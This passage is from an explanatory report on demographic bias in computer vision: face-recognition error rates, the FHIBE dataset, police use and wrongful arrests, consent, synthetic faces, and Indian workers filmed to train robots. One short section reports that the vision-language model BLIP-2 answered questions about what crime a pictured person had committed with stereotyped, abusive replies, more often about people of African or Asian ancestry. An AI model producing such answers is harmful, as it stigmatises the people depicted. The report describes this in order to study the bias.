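chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an example with invented figures, police search a database for someone who is not in it. The database holds 10,000 people of that person's sex, age group and region of birth. If the false-positive rate is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%. If the rate is 23 times as high, the chance is about 90%. NIST cautions that the formula used here fits only systems that search by comparing one pair of faces at a time.

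Algorithms have become much more accurate overall. NIST has found that errors roughly halve every two years, and by March 2026 the best algorithm missed about one true match in 500 when comparing police photographs, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. The ratios between different groups' error rates have not fallen as steadily. The Federation looked at eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their ratios for region, sex and age, Sensetime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. Companies can evidently reduce the disparity, but they rarely disclose enough about their data for outsiders to see how.

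NIST's explanation of the errors supports part of the critics' argument. Poor photography can cause false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong height for a very short person. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group. NIST writes that under-representation of the group in the training data can cause this. It does not say how much of the observed difference arises that way, and it has no access to most companies' training data.

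### FHIBE, a test set made with consent

Sony AI's FHIBE, published in *Nature* in November 2025, is an attempt to test for bias without scraping images or guessing the characteristics of the people in them. It has 10,318 images, taken between 2011 and 2024, of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. The participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, as well as details such as their pose and hair. Paid annotators marked 33 keypoints on each body and outlined 28 kinds of region, such as "left arm" and "jewellery".

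Xiang and colleagues wrote the consent forms to comply with European data-protection law. Participants may withdraw at any time and keep their pay. If they withdraw, Sony tries to replace their pictures with similar ones. Users of the dataset may not try to identify anyone. The researchers had an image generator paint over bystanders, number plates and similar details in about a tenth of the images, and checked the results by hand. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the local minimum wage.

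The final dataset cost about $74 per image, not counting the researchers' salaries. The team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent roughly another $450,000 on checking, legal services and the data platform. It discarded nearly two-thirds of the images, including 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms and 3,848 because the people who submitted them might not have been the people shown.

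FHIBE also has gaps. Participants had to pass a short English test, which was meant to ensure that they understood the terms but excluded most people who know no English. To protect privacy, the team published only totals for disability, pregnancy, height and weight. Outsiders therefore can't use FHIBE to check whether a model fails on disabled people, the group for whom the evidence of failure in pose estimation is strongest.

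Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks:

| Task | What a model does | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation | Locates joints and other body points | COCO |
| Person segmentation | Marks the pixels that show a person | COCO |
| Person detection | Draws a box around each person | COCO |
| Face detection | Draws a box around each face | VGGFace2 or WIDER FACE |
| Face parsing | Marks the eyes, mouth, skin and so on | CelebAMask-HQ |
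| Face verification | Decides whether two pictures show the same person | VGGFace2 or MS-Celeb-1M |
| Face reconstruction | Encodes a face as numbers and redraws it | FFHQ |
| Face super-resolution | Sharpens a low-resolution face | FFHQ |

They compared groups by the median score of their pictures:

disparity = 1 − (worst group's median ÷ best group's median)

If the best group's median is 0.90 and the worst group's is 0.72, for example, the disparity is 0.2 (1 − 0.72/0.90). The researchers left out groups with fewer than ten people and pairs of groups whose difference could easily be due to chance. They analysed face verification separately because it compares pairs of pictures and so doesn't produce a score for each picture.

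The models tended to do best on groups aged 18 to 29, with lighter skin and Asian ancestry, and worst on groups aged 50 or older, with darker skin and African ancestry. This fits the critics' account, but the pattern varied so much between models that an audit of one face detector is a poor guide to another. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on people with "he" pronouns, fairly light skin and African ancestry. Another, MTCNN, did best on people with "she" pronouns, the same skin type and African ancestry, and worst on people with "he" pronouns, medium skin and European ancestry.

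The disparities were largest for groups defined by several attributes at once, especially by both skin tone and ancestry. This is probably partly a statistical effect, because dividing the same people into more and smaller groups makes the best and worst results more extreme, even if the model performs equally well for everyone. The researchers' significance tests reduce this problem, but the gaps between pairs of groups that pass these tests are still likely to be exaggerated.

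The models' training data is public, so FHIBE avoids one limitation of Gender Shades. But Xiang and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not show that adding people to COCO would have removed a disparity.

### When the cause is pose, hair or a hidden leg

FHIBE's detailed labels let the researchers look for confounders, which are factors that vary with group membership and may be the real cause of a difference in errors. The need for this is clearest in person detection. The detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, a Meta dataset of 50,000 people whose skin tone annotators judged by eye.

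Both results can be correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector finds 98% of people in full view and 80% of people who are partly hidden, whatever their skin tone:

| | Darker skin: in full view | Darker skin: found | Lighter skin: in full view | Lighter skin: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set 1 | 90% | 96.2% | 70% | 92.6% |
| Test set 2 | 70% | 92.6% | 90% | 96.2% |

An auditor with test set 1 would conclude that the detector was biased against lighter skin, and one with test set 2 would conclude the opposite.

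Confounders seem to have affected these comparisons. Xiang and colleagues found that performance depended on the person's pose, whether they were hugging someone, the shape of the image and how many keypoints were visible. When they repeated the comparison for one detector, Faster R-CNN, using only pictures with many visible keypoints, they found no significant difference by skin tone. This does not prove that skin tone has no effect, because a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller sample, but it does make the raw figures from either dataset weak evidence of an effect. The audit of action-recognition models avoided such confounders by changing only the skin of computer-generated people, though this made its images less realistic.

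A performance gap can still disadvantage a group when a confounder explains it. Three face-verification models were less accurate for women, and the researchers traced this to women's hairstyles, which varied more from picture to picture. A woman whose bank app locks her out after a haircut is worse off than a man who always has the same haircut. Because the disadvantage arises through hair, a developer could reduce it by making the model less sensitive to hairstyle, without collecting more women's faces. Similarly, RetinaFace had more trouble with men's faces partly because more of the men were bald, and face-parsing models did worse on older people largely because of grey or white beards.

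The number of people from a group in a dataset is a crude measure of what a model has been trained on. A dataset might include equal numbers of men and women but show each woman with only one hairstyle, and a verification model trained on it could still perform poorly on women.

### Nine pictures per group

Combining pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE into 1,234 intersectional groups. The largest has 1,129 images, the smallest has one, and the median is nine. In a group of nine images, a single error changes the error rate by 11 percentage points. Even if a model makes no errors on all nine, its true error rate for the group could still be as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

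Even that is optimistic, because it treats the nine pictures as independent. FHIBE has about six pictures of each main participant, so nine pictures may show only two people. If one of them wears a hat in every picture, any difference the audit finds may be due to the hat.

To have a good chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one, an auditor needs roughly 430 independent pictures in each group. Most of FHIBE's 1,234 groups have far fewer, so auditors can use them only to identify possible disparities to investigate. This is a problem for critics who want audits to reflect every combination of attributes, because the people most likely to be missing from the training data are also likely to be too few in the test data to show that a system performs worse for them.

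FHIBE's pictures are also easier than most. People are usually near the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many of the models scored higher on FHIBE than on scraped pictures.

### Stereotypes in two older models

Xiang and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2. Given a choice of descriptions, CLIP picked a gender-neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as though a person were male by default. It often got the gender of men with long hair wrong. It was also more likely to associate people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones.

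When the researchers asked BLIP-2 about the job of a person in a picture, some answers were harmless, such as "teacher", but others were stereotypes, such as "drug dealer". When they asked what crime someone had committed, the model should have declined to answer. It gave abusive answers more often about people with African or Asian ancestry, darker skin or male pronouns.

A shortage of pictures is unlikely to have caused these answers, which have more to do with how the data depicts people than with how many it includes. A model can learn to associate a group with crime from captions that mention the two together, and more pictures with similar captions would strengthen the association.

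CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023. The results show what web data can teach a model, but they are not evidence about the assistants people use in 2026, which developers train further on how to answer such questions. Other disparities, including the income gap in recognising household objects, have persisted through several generations of models.

### The dispute over data

The best-known argument about the role of data began in June 2020, when a program for sharpening blurred faces turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the training pictures showed mainly white people, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that biased datasets aren't the only reason machine learning causes harm.

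Good evidence supports LeCun's explanation. A 2011 study found that Western face-recognition algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces, as one would expect if each team had trained on the faces it could easily get. The Federation of American Scientists gives an extreme hypothetical example, in which a model trained on pictures that included only one Black person might learn to treat dark skin as the mark of that individual. It would then confuse Black people with one another, the false-positive pattern that NIST measures.

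But balanced data does not reliably produce balanced results. The Federation cites experiments in which models trained on equal numbers of men and women, or of people of different races, still did better on some groups. In some cases, a less balanced dataset gave fairer and more accurate results. BUPT-Balancedface, a training dataset, included equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but other researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame.

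The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a data problem. If it means too few people from a group, BUPT-Balancedface had none. If it means anything about the pictures that causes a model to make errors, face size and hairstyles both count. This wider definition makes LeCun's position much easier to defend, but the remedy is no longer just to add people.

Some causes of unequal performance lie outside the training data, however it is defined. A camera may underexpose dark skin. A formula taken from a few cadavers may give the wrong mass for a patient's leg, no matter how many patients a developer films. A police database may contain more people from one group, which gives members of that group more chances of a false match. The threshold for declaring a match can matter most, as the British police found.

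### A known bias in a British police database

British police use software to search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software that police run around 25,000 searches a month, typically with images from security cameras, phones or doorbells. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the country's measurement institute, did the tests for the Home Office and found that if the right person was in the database, the software returned that person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used.

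The laboratory also measured how often a search for someone who was *not* in the database returned a candidate anyway. At a low threshold, the results were as follows, as reported in The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025):

| Group | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
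| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for Black women was about 25 times the figure for Black men. Reporting by ethnicity alone would have greatly overstated the problem for Black men and greatly understated it for Black women.

The police had known about the bias for over a year. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents showing that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

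Nobody retrained the model during this episode. Its training data may well explain why the scores differed between groups, but the size of the disparity in use depended on a threshold that people could change, and they knowingly chose the more biased setting. They had a reason, because the higher threshold would also have removed some correct leads. The documents don't establish how many, so it is hard to judge how serious that loss would have been.

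Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were also using an old version of the software, 5.5 from 2020, when the manufacturer had reached 5.9. Grother, presenting NIST's results up to 2026, lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. Even accurate tests of the newest software can therefore describe better software than the police have.

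Newer systems can do better. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the planned replacement, from Idemia, reports settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports a similar result at two threshold settings of a system that scans crowds. The tests could have missed small differences, but they are good evidence that face recognition can work without large disparities.

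By November 2025, no British force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. A year later, the police inspectorate found that some officers did not know that a match is only a lead. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage, the inspectors also found searches that used blurred pictures or pictures of several people. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

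### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors by March 2026, most of them of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen in June. In every case described below, the software suggested the wrong person, but police also had reasons to doubt the match:

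| Person arrested | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Robert Williams | The suspect's face was in shadow, and police did not check Williams's alibi |
| Christopher Gatlin | The picture was grainy and showed a hooded, partly covered face |
| Porcha Woodruff | Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the footage was not |
| Trevis Williams | Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's description |
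| Dillon, in Florida | Dillon said he was more than 300 miles away |
| Angela Lipps | The crime was in North Dakota, where Lipps had never been |

Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home. US Marshals had arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting, and she is now suing the city of Fargo for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

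Police sometimes mistake an eyewitness identification for independent confirmation of a facial recognition match. A search of millions of faces picks out whoever looks most like the suspect, and a witness who then sees that person's photograph may choose it because of the same resemblance, even if it shows the wrong person. The victim in Trevis Williams's case picked him out of a set of photographs. In Gatlin's case, police also steered the victim towards him, which they later admitted was improper.

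In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests that rest only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. The police department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

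The arrests show that errors in face recognition can do grave harm, but they are much weaker evidence that gaps in training data explain why most of the victims are Black. A dozen cases are too few for statistics, and they are only the ones that came to light. Black people may also be over-represented among those the police search for and those whose photographs they hold, which would lead to more wrongful arrests of Black people even if the model were equally accurate for all racial groups. NIST's findings make it likely that higher false-positive rates contributed, but nobody has shown how much.

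### Shops, street checks and cars

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Because of false matches, staff followed customers, told them to leave or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

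At least three things contributed to the unequal harm. The model may have been less accurate for Black and Asian customers, which is the only one of the three problems that a better training dataset would have helped with. Rite Aid had also installed the system mainly in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents, so Black and Asian customers were more exposed to its errors. Finally, the company used poor photographs, did not test the system's accuracy and failed to warn staff that a match could be wrong.

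Unequal use can cause a disparity even when a model makes no errors. Officers in South Wales can photograph someone with a phone and check the face against police databases. In 2025 they did this to 257 adults and 14 children. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which draws partly on the *Guardian*, compares the 24% of scanned people who were from ethnic minorities with their share of the area's population, about 7%, and of the people arrested there, 11%. The officers chose whom to scan, so the difference arose before the software compared any faces. If the software made mistakes at the same rate for everyone scanned, people from ethnic minorities would still experience about four times as many per head of population as white people.

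Warnings about biased data often cite pedestrian detection, because a car that fails to detect someone may kill them. FHIBE and FACET provide only indirect evidence about this risk. Their person-detection results differ on which skin tones are at a disadvantage, and they come from general-purpose detectors tested on ordinary photographs, not from cars. Most people in FHIBE's images are near the camera and in plain view, whereas a car must also detect people who are far away, badly lit or partly hidden. Detection errors on FHIBE were concentrated among partly hidden people, so tests on easy pictures could miss a serious problem. Cars may also have radar or laser sensors that compensate for a camera's mistakes. To show that a gap in the data had caused a collision, investigators would need to establish that the car failed to detect the pedestrian and that the same system would have detected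 someone else in the same place and light.

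## Whether including more people is the remedy

Adding synthetic wheelchair users to training data made models better at recognising real ones, and adding photographs of African household objects made models better at recognising those objects. Anyone who wants such systems to work therefore has a reason to collect more data. But the people pictured may not have agreed to appear, and they may be no better off once a machine can recognise them. The three main responses from researchers and critics are to include more people but ask them first, to refuse to be included, at least in face recognition, and to generate pictures of people who do not exist.

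### Asking people first

Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed version of the first answer in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*. They worked at Sony AI, which later made FHIBE, whose participants can withdraw and keep their pay. They recommend that people making datasets to test models for fairness write down what the data is for and who may use it before collecting any images, because a statement written afterwards is too easy to fit to whatever was collected. Ideally, other researchers would also review the plan before collection begins.

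Consent requires that people have enough information about the project, understand it, and agree without pressure. Dataset makers have often treated a Creative Commons licence on a photograph as permission, which Andrews and colleagues consider a mistake. A photographer can waive copyright in a picture but can't agree to the use of somebody else's face. For children, a guardian must consent, and a child who objects must be left out even if the guardian agrees. Pay should be above the minimum wage, but not so high that people in need feel unable to refuse.

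To diversify a face-recognition dataset, recruiters collected face scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in return for five-dollar Starbucks gift cards, according to the AI Now Institute. The institute links this to what the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls predatory inclusion, in which programmes include marginalised people but do them more harm than good.

Sloane, Jacobs and Moss want to apply the consent principle to human movement. In their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, they imagine a brightly coloured truck touring American towns with a motion-capture studio inside. Local schools, employers and community groups would announce its arrival. Visitors could look round a small exhibition on the history of motion capture and then volunteer to be recorded. They would choose on a form which uses to allow, such as athletics, animation or surveillance. They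 would take home the recording and a short animation with a character of their choice.

The truck is only a proposal, but it has a precedent. Researchers working on sign-language recognition have paid deaf signers for recordings and let them review, edit and delete their contributions. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that a large store of body data would attract thieves, and that someone could use it to identify the volunteers. They suggest that local governments might look after the data.

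The consent form is harder to make work than the truck. A volunteer can allow animation and forbid surveillance, but a pose model trained for animation will also locate joints in security camera footage. The volunteer's choice would need to bind everyone who later used the model, not just the first company to receive the recordings.

Cost is the usual objection to consent. A dataset of two billion pictures, the size of LAION, would cost more than $2 billion at GeoDE's price of $1.08 a picture and about $148 billion at FHIBE's $74. Andrews and colleagues accept that their recommendations may not scale to billions of images, but reply that organisations already spend heavily on training models and could spend more on the people in the data, and that smaller groups could share the expense. They also question whether datasets need to be so large. Their reply is convincing for test sets, which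 can be small, but less so for general-purpose training data, where developers have relied on quantity.

A further objection would remain even if volunteers consented freely. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024), a paper on synthetic data, cites Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's point that information volunteered by a few people can reveal the same thing about many others. If 10,000 Black volunteers help to improve a face-recognition system, their consent may be valid, but the police can use the system on people who were never asked and would have refused.

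### Refusing to be recognised

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer and organiser Nabil Hassein accepts that the software often fails on Black faces because of unrepresentative data, and sympathises with people who want to fix it. But Hassein, who favours abolishing police and prisons, asks who would benefit from the fix.

By 2017 about half of American adults were in a police face-recognition database, many because of a driving-licence photograph. Police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died from injuries suffered in police custody. Hassein argues that police will not use face recognition to benefit Black people, so making it recognise them more reliably only makes them easier to watch, and its failures might even give them "some temporary advantages". Hassein wants people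 to demand a ban and, in the meantime, develop ways to confuse the software, such as glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras. Hassein also wants communities to build technology for their own benefit.

*Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) extends the argument to how companies talk about ethics. A company that announces a more inclusive product admits that the old one did harm, but also presents itself as the one to fix it. The discussion leaves out whether to build the product at all, and Hoffmann observes that the word "no" is almost absent from it. After Gender Shades, for example, Microsoft announced improvements and IBM released a more varied collection of faces, but neither response gave the people the software had misread any say over its use. Crawford and Paglen also deny that balancing a dataset is enough, but Hoffmann goes further and argues that offering inclusion weakens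 resistance.

Hoffmann chose the examples for their range and calls the reading of them open-ended, so the examples can't show how often companies use inclusion in this way. While the article was under revision, IBM said it would stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to police. Hoffmann found the long-term effect unclear, but the announcements suggest that companies can sometimes refuse to develop or sell a technology.

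Refusing to be in a dataset may also protect the person who refuses. Whitney and Norman cite evidence that having your face in a training dataset makes a model better at recognising you in particular. Staying out would therefore make you slightly harder to find, even if the system's accuracy for your group did not change.

Andrews and colleagues respond to refusal by arguing that "remaining unseen does not protect against being mis-seen". NIST's results make this reply stronger than it would have been in 2017. Hassein was mainly discussing software that failed to detect Black faces, a failure that can hide someone. But the largest differences between groups in NIST's tests are in false positives, which don't hide anyone and can lead to a wrongful arrest.

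A ban would prevent both kinds of error. Hassein's argument is therefore a reasonable case for banning police face recognition, but a poor one for leaving a system inaccurate while police continue to use it. It also applies less well to other tasks. A wheelchair user gains no freedom when a car fails to detect the chair, nor does a patient with a prosthesis when a clinic's software misjudges the weight of a leg. Hassein is still right to ask who benefits, but in these cases the person pictured can benefit.

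### Inventing the people

Synthetic people appear to avoid the dispute, since people who don't exist can't be exploited or arrested. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) presents synthetic faces as a way to address the ethical problems, wrong labels and demographic imbalances of scraped collections.

*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough attempts to build a balanced face dataset. A face-recognition network represents each face as a list of numbers, which the researchers treated as a point on a many-dimensional sphere. They trained a generator on about 50,000 of these points, taken from photographs of real people, to produce new points for a requested age, race and gender. A second model turned the new points into faces. After discarding faulty or overly similar faces, the researchers used other models to place the rest in scenes. The resulting dataset has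 about 150,000 captioned pictures, roughly ten for each invented person, and is far more evenly balanced by age, race and gender than the collections of real faces they compared it with.

They also trained a face-recognition model on 500,000 simpler pictures from the same generator, and compared it with models trained on two other synthetic datasets. For each test, they set a single threshold that allowed one false match in a thousand overall, and then compared how often each group's true matches were missed:

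ratio = worst-off group's miss rate ÷ overall miss rate

| Training data | Racial groups, average of five standard tests | Test with balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Face | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| HyperFace | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| SynthFaces | 1.10 | 1.01 |

A ratio of 1 means that no group has a higher rate of missed matches than the average. SynthFaces comes closest, but Karpukhin and colleagues also report that it was less accurate overall, which can make a model look fairer than it is. If a model misses 80% of matches overall, the ratio can't exceed 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), even if the model misses every match in one group. The three models also differed in ways other than the balance of their training data, including the number of pictures and the network design. The ratio covers only missed matches, so it doesn't show whether false matches also became more equal.

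The invented people are also not entirely independent of real ones. Some of the 50,000 points came from FFHQ, a collection of faces scraped without consent. To check that the generator was not copying anyone, the researchers measured how far each invented face was from the nearest real one. The average was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. But an average does not show how close the closest pairs are, and those pairs are the ones that threaten privacy. The researchers say they offer no formal guarantee.

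Whitney and Norman make two objections to synthetic data in general. They call the first diversity-washing, which means making a dataset look varied without representing the people it is supposed to include. When one of them built synthetic faces to test face-recognition software, the commercial tool returned mostly white men and women even with race set to random, because it had too few variations for Black women and for Asian and Middle Eastern people. Another example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, whose 100,000 faces derive from scans of 511 people, 30 of them Black men. A count of the finished pictures could show thousands of Black men, all of them variations on the same 30 heads. SURREAL's makers likewise produced more pictures of bodies without measuring more people.

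An experiment by Karpukhin and colleagues shows that a set of faces can be demographically balanced and still lack variety. They asked FLUX.2, an image generator, for 1,000 faces, working through a list of demographic descriptions. The labels were fairly balanced, but the faces looked alike. The average distance from one face to its nearest neighbour was 0.20, compared with 0.75 for their own generator.

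The second objection is that synthetic data can let companies avoid getting consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data, usually by showing that the companies lacked proper consent. If a company trains a face generator on improperly collected photographs and then trains its product on the generated faces, investigators have to trace the photographs through two models. Whitney and Norman also point out that people whose photographs were used to train a generator can't take part in decisions about it if they don't know their photographs were used.

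Defenders of synthetic data can cite the wheelchair study as evidence that synthetic diversity can help, as long as somebody tests the result on real people. *Beyond Real Faces* describes synthetic test sets as the weaker branch of the field and calls for research into generating faces without real data at any stage. Whitney and Norman themselves see promise in synthetic data that communities make to represent themselves. Those communities would have a say in what the pictures show, though they would still need to control how others used the pictures.

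### Cameras on workers' heads

India is a difficult case for all three answers, as thousands of people there now wear cameras to record their work for robot developers. Developers can also guide a robot by remote control and record its movements, but this is slow and expensive, and simulations don't fully reproduce the weight and feel of real objects. One estimate puts demand for first-person video at 100 million to one billion hours over the next two to three years. Kava (2026) reports in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that a single Indian company, Awign, records more than 1,000 hours a day.

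Some people do this at home. *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who films herself slicing mangoes in her kitchen in Chennai. The data company Objectways pays her 250 rupees an hour, a little over two dollars. She asked who else would pay her that for housework, and said she might get a robot herself one day. At an Objectways studio, 21-year-old Rani N. records about 90 four-minute videos a day, many of which show her folding a towel on different parts of a bed. The company changes the wallpaper after a few thousand hours to give its clients variety.

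Others record their ordinary jobs. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) describes thousands of factory workers wearing cameras, and a fear among many of them of surveillance, job losses and weak legal protection. How much the workers know, and what they get in return, varies widely:

| Place | Company collecting the video | What workers received | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
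| Homes | Objectways | 250 rupees an hour | That the video trains robots |
| A market in Bengaluru | Instawork | 300 rupees an hour at first, later 200 or less | That the video trains robots, but they had no written contract |
| Two garment factories near Delhi | Egolab | A carton of mango drink, on top of their normal wages | Conflicting explanations that left out robots |

In the market, Kava found that Instawork's recruiters had explained the project aloud and told some vendors that the robots might eventually do their work. The tailor Sushmitha said this "doesn't feel okay" but that she was being paid for it now, though her pay then fell without warning.

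Workers in the garment factories had less information about why they were being filmed. The website openDemocracy interviewed 20 of them for an article that The India Forum republished as *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026). Staff at one factory told workers that clients would see the quality of their stitching and place more orders. Others said the video would help train new employees or measure output. Some managers did not know the purpose either. Ankush Yadav, a tailor, and some friends opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips that included their conversations.

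The factories had their own reason to take part, because Egolab offered employers free reports on how workers spent their time. According to Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, one sample report attributed 51% of idle time to socialising and noted that workers had gathered near a particular camera. The same recording could therefore train a robot and help a manager discipline the person wearing the camera.

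These arrangements differ widely in how well they meet the three conditions for consent. The factory workers lacked basic information. The market vendors had more but could not hold the company to its terms. Home filming comes closest to meaningful consent, since people choose when to record and know why. It also pays well by local standards. One of the factory's tailors earned 15,108 rupees a month before a pay rise in April. Someone filming at home could earn that in about 60 hours if there was enough work. Even with good pay, the choice may not be free. Clifton Rosario, a trade-union leader, told Kava that agreement alone does not make such an arrangement lawful, citing a 1982 Supreme Court judgment that recognised poverty as a form of compulsion. As far as the reporting shows, no court has applied that reasoning to the vendors.

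The companies dispute parts of this account. Egolab states in its documents that workers volunteer and can withdraw at any time, and that it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. Arnav Kabra, its head of business operations, told Scroll that Egolab had obtained consent "in our own way" but did not explain how. Workers at the factory said nobody had asked them. Instawork says people review the rate before accepting work and can ask for their data to be deleted, but none of the vendors Kava interviewed knew of a way to do so. Ravi Shankar, the head of Objectways, expects robots to take over some jobs and free people for better ones. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another data company, imagines a welder in India supervising a robot in Prague.

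Workers in the two factories had no formal way to refuse, so they resisted informally. They took the cameras off when they went to the toilet and did not put them back on. Some repeatedly removed them during a shift to spoil the recording, and one told Scroll that they sometimes switched the camera off. A manager said no worker had kept the camera on for all eight hours. The trials ended after about two weeks. Workers' resistance may have contributed, but a wave of strikes over pay was also disrupting the area, and the companies have not explained why they ended the trials.

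More cameras in Indian kitchens and workshops will help fill the geographic gaps in earlier datasets. Footage of the tailors' hands is now part of the training data, but the tailors do not decide which tasks robots should learn or who owns the result. Hassein's question also applies here, because a better record of how people sew may mainly benefit whoever wants to replace them.

### What Indian law covers

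India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but most of its consent rules will not take effect until mid-2027, according to The India Forum. Even then, the Act may only partly protect these workers. *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* (Pasi, 2026) divides the process into two stages.

The first is recording. Egolab's collectors wrote down each camera's serial number beside a worker's ID, so the footage was probably personal data at that point. But section 7(i) of the Act lets employers process personal data without consent for employment purposes or to protect themselves from loss. Pasi thinks this exemption could plausibly cover the productivity reports but not the sale of the video to robotics companies.

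The second stage is turning the recordings into a dataset. Once a company has removed everything that identifies a worker, the Act may no longer apply, and Pasi notes that the Act has no explicit test for when this happens. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, told Scroll that first-person video of hands already does not count as personal data, because there is no direct link between the person recorded and the person harmed.

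Kapoor therefore favours collective rights over individual consent. The case for this is practical as well as moral. About 45 million people work in India's textile industry, and a robot might learn to sew from a few thousand of them. One tailor who withdrew would lose the pay without protecting anyone's job, while a union might negotiate for all the workers. Kapoor doubts robots will take over the industry soon, and bargaining would be easier before they did.

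Protection is also lacking inside people's homes. Pronto, an app for hiring domestic workers, ran a pilot in which workers wore cameras while cleaning. The company says customers could choose whether to allow it. Pasi observes that the worker wearing the camera hardly features in these arrangements. India's technology ministry is examining the pilot.

### One million hours

Developers can also collect video of people from the web without paying anyone to wear a camera. Deng and Zhou (2026) introduced *HumanNet*, a dataset of one million hours of video. Ego4D, a well-known collection of first-person video, has about 3,670 hours. HumanNet combines first-person video with footage of people filmed by others. Deng and Zhou started with a list of search terms, expanded it automatically and downloaded matching videos. They added existing datasets and some recordings of their own. Software then removed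 duplicates and poor footage, estimated the positions of bodies and hands, and wrote the captions.

To test whether such video is useful for robots, Deng and Zhou trained one model on 1,000 hours of HumanNet's first-person video and another on 100 hours of recordings from real robots, then trained both on the same 34 hours of robot data. The model first trained on human video predicted the robot's actions about as well as the other, and slightly better on several groups of tasks. This supports the idea that video of people can partly replace expensive robot data, though predicting recorded actions is an easier test than getting a robot to fold a towel.

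The test does not show which people's towels the robot could fold. Deng and Zhou acknowledge that a very large dataset can still be biased towards certain places, occupations, income levels, body types and household routines. They warn that its size could create "an illusion of universality". Their statistics describe features of the footage such as activity, scene, viewpoint and movement, but give little idea of where the people live or what their bodies are like.

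Some of HumanNet's processing could make the gaps worse. Clips count as ready for use with robots only if software can fit the person's movements closely to a standard humanoid skeleton. Clips of people who have one arm, or whose movements a pose model can't follow, are more likely to fail this check. The people whom earlier systems measured badly could then be missing from the part of the dataset that robot developers find most useful. Researchers could look for this by comparing a random sample of accepted clips with a sample of rejected ones.

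Scraping also raises the older problem of consent. Deng and Zhou acknowledge that many people in the videos did not expect their activities to be used to train machines. They call for checking licences, removing sensitive material and, where necessary, limiting access before any public release. These precautions are sensible, but none amounts to consent from the people filmed.

### Why people can rarely withdraw

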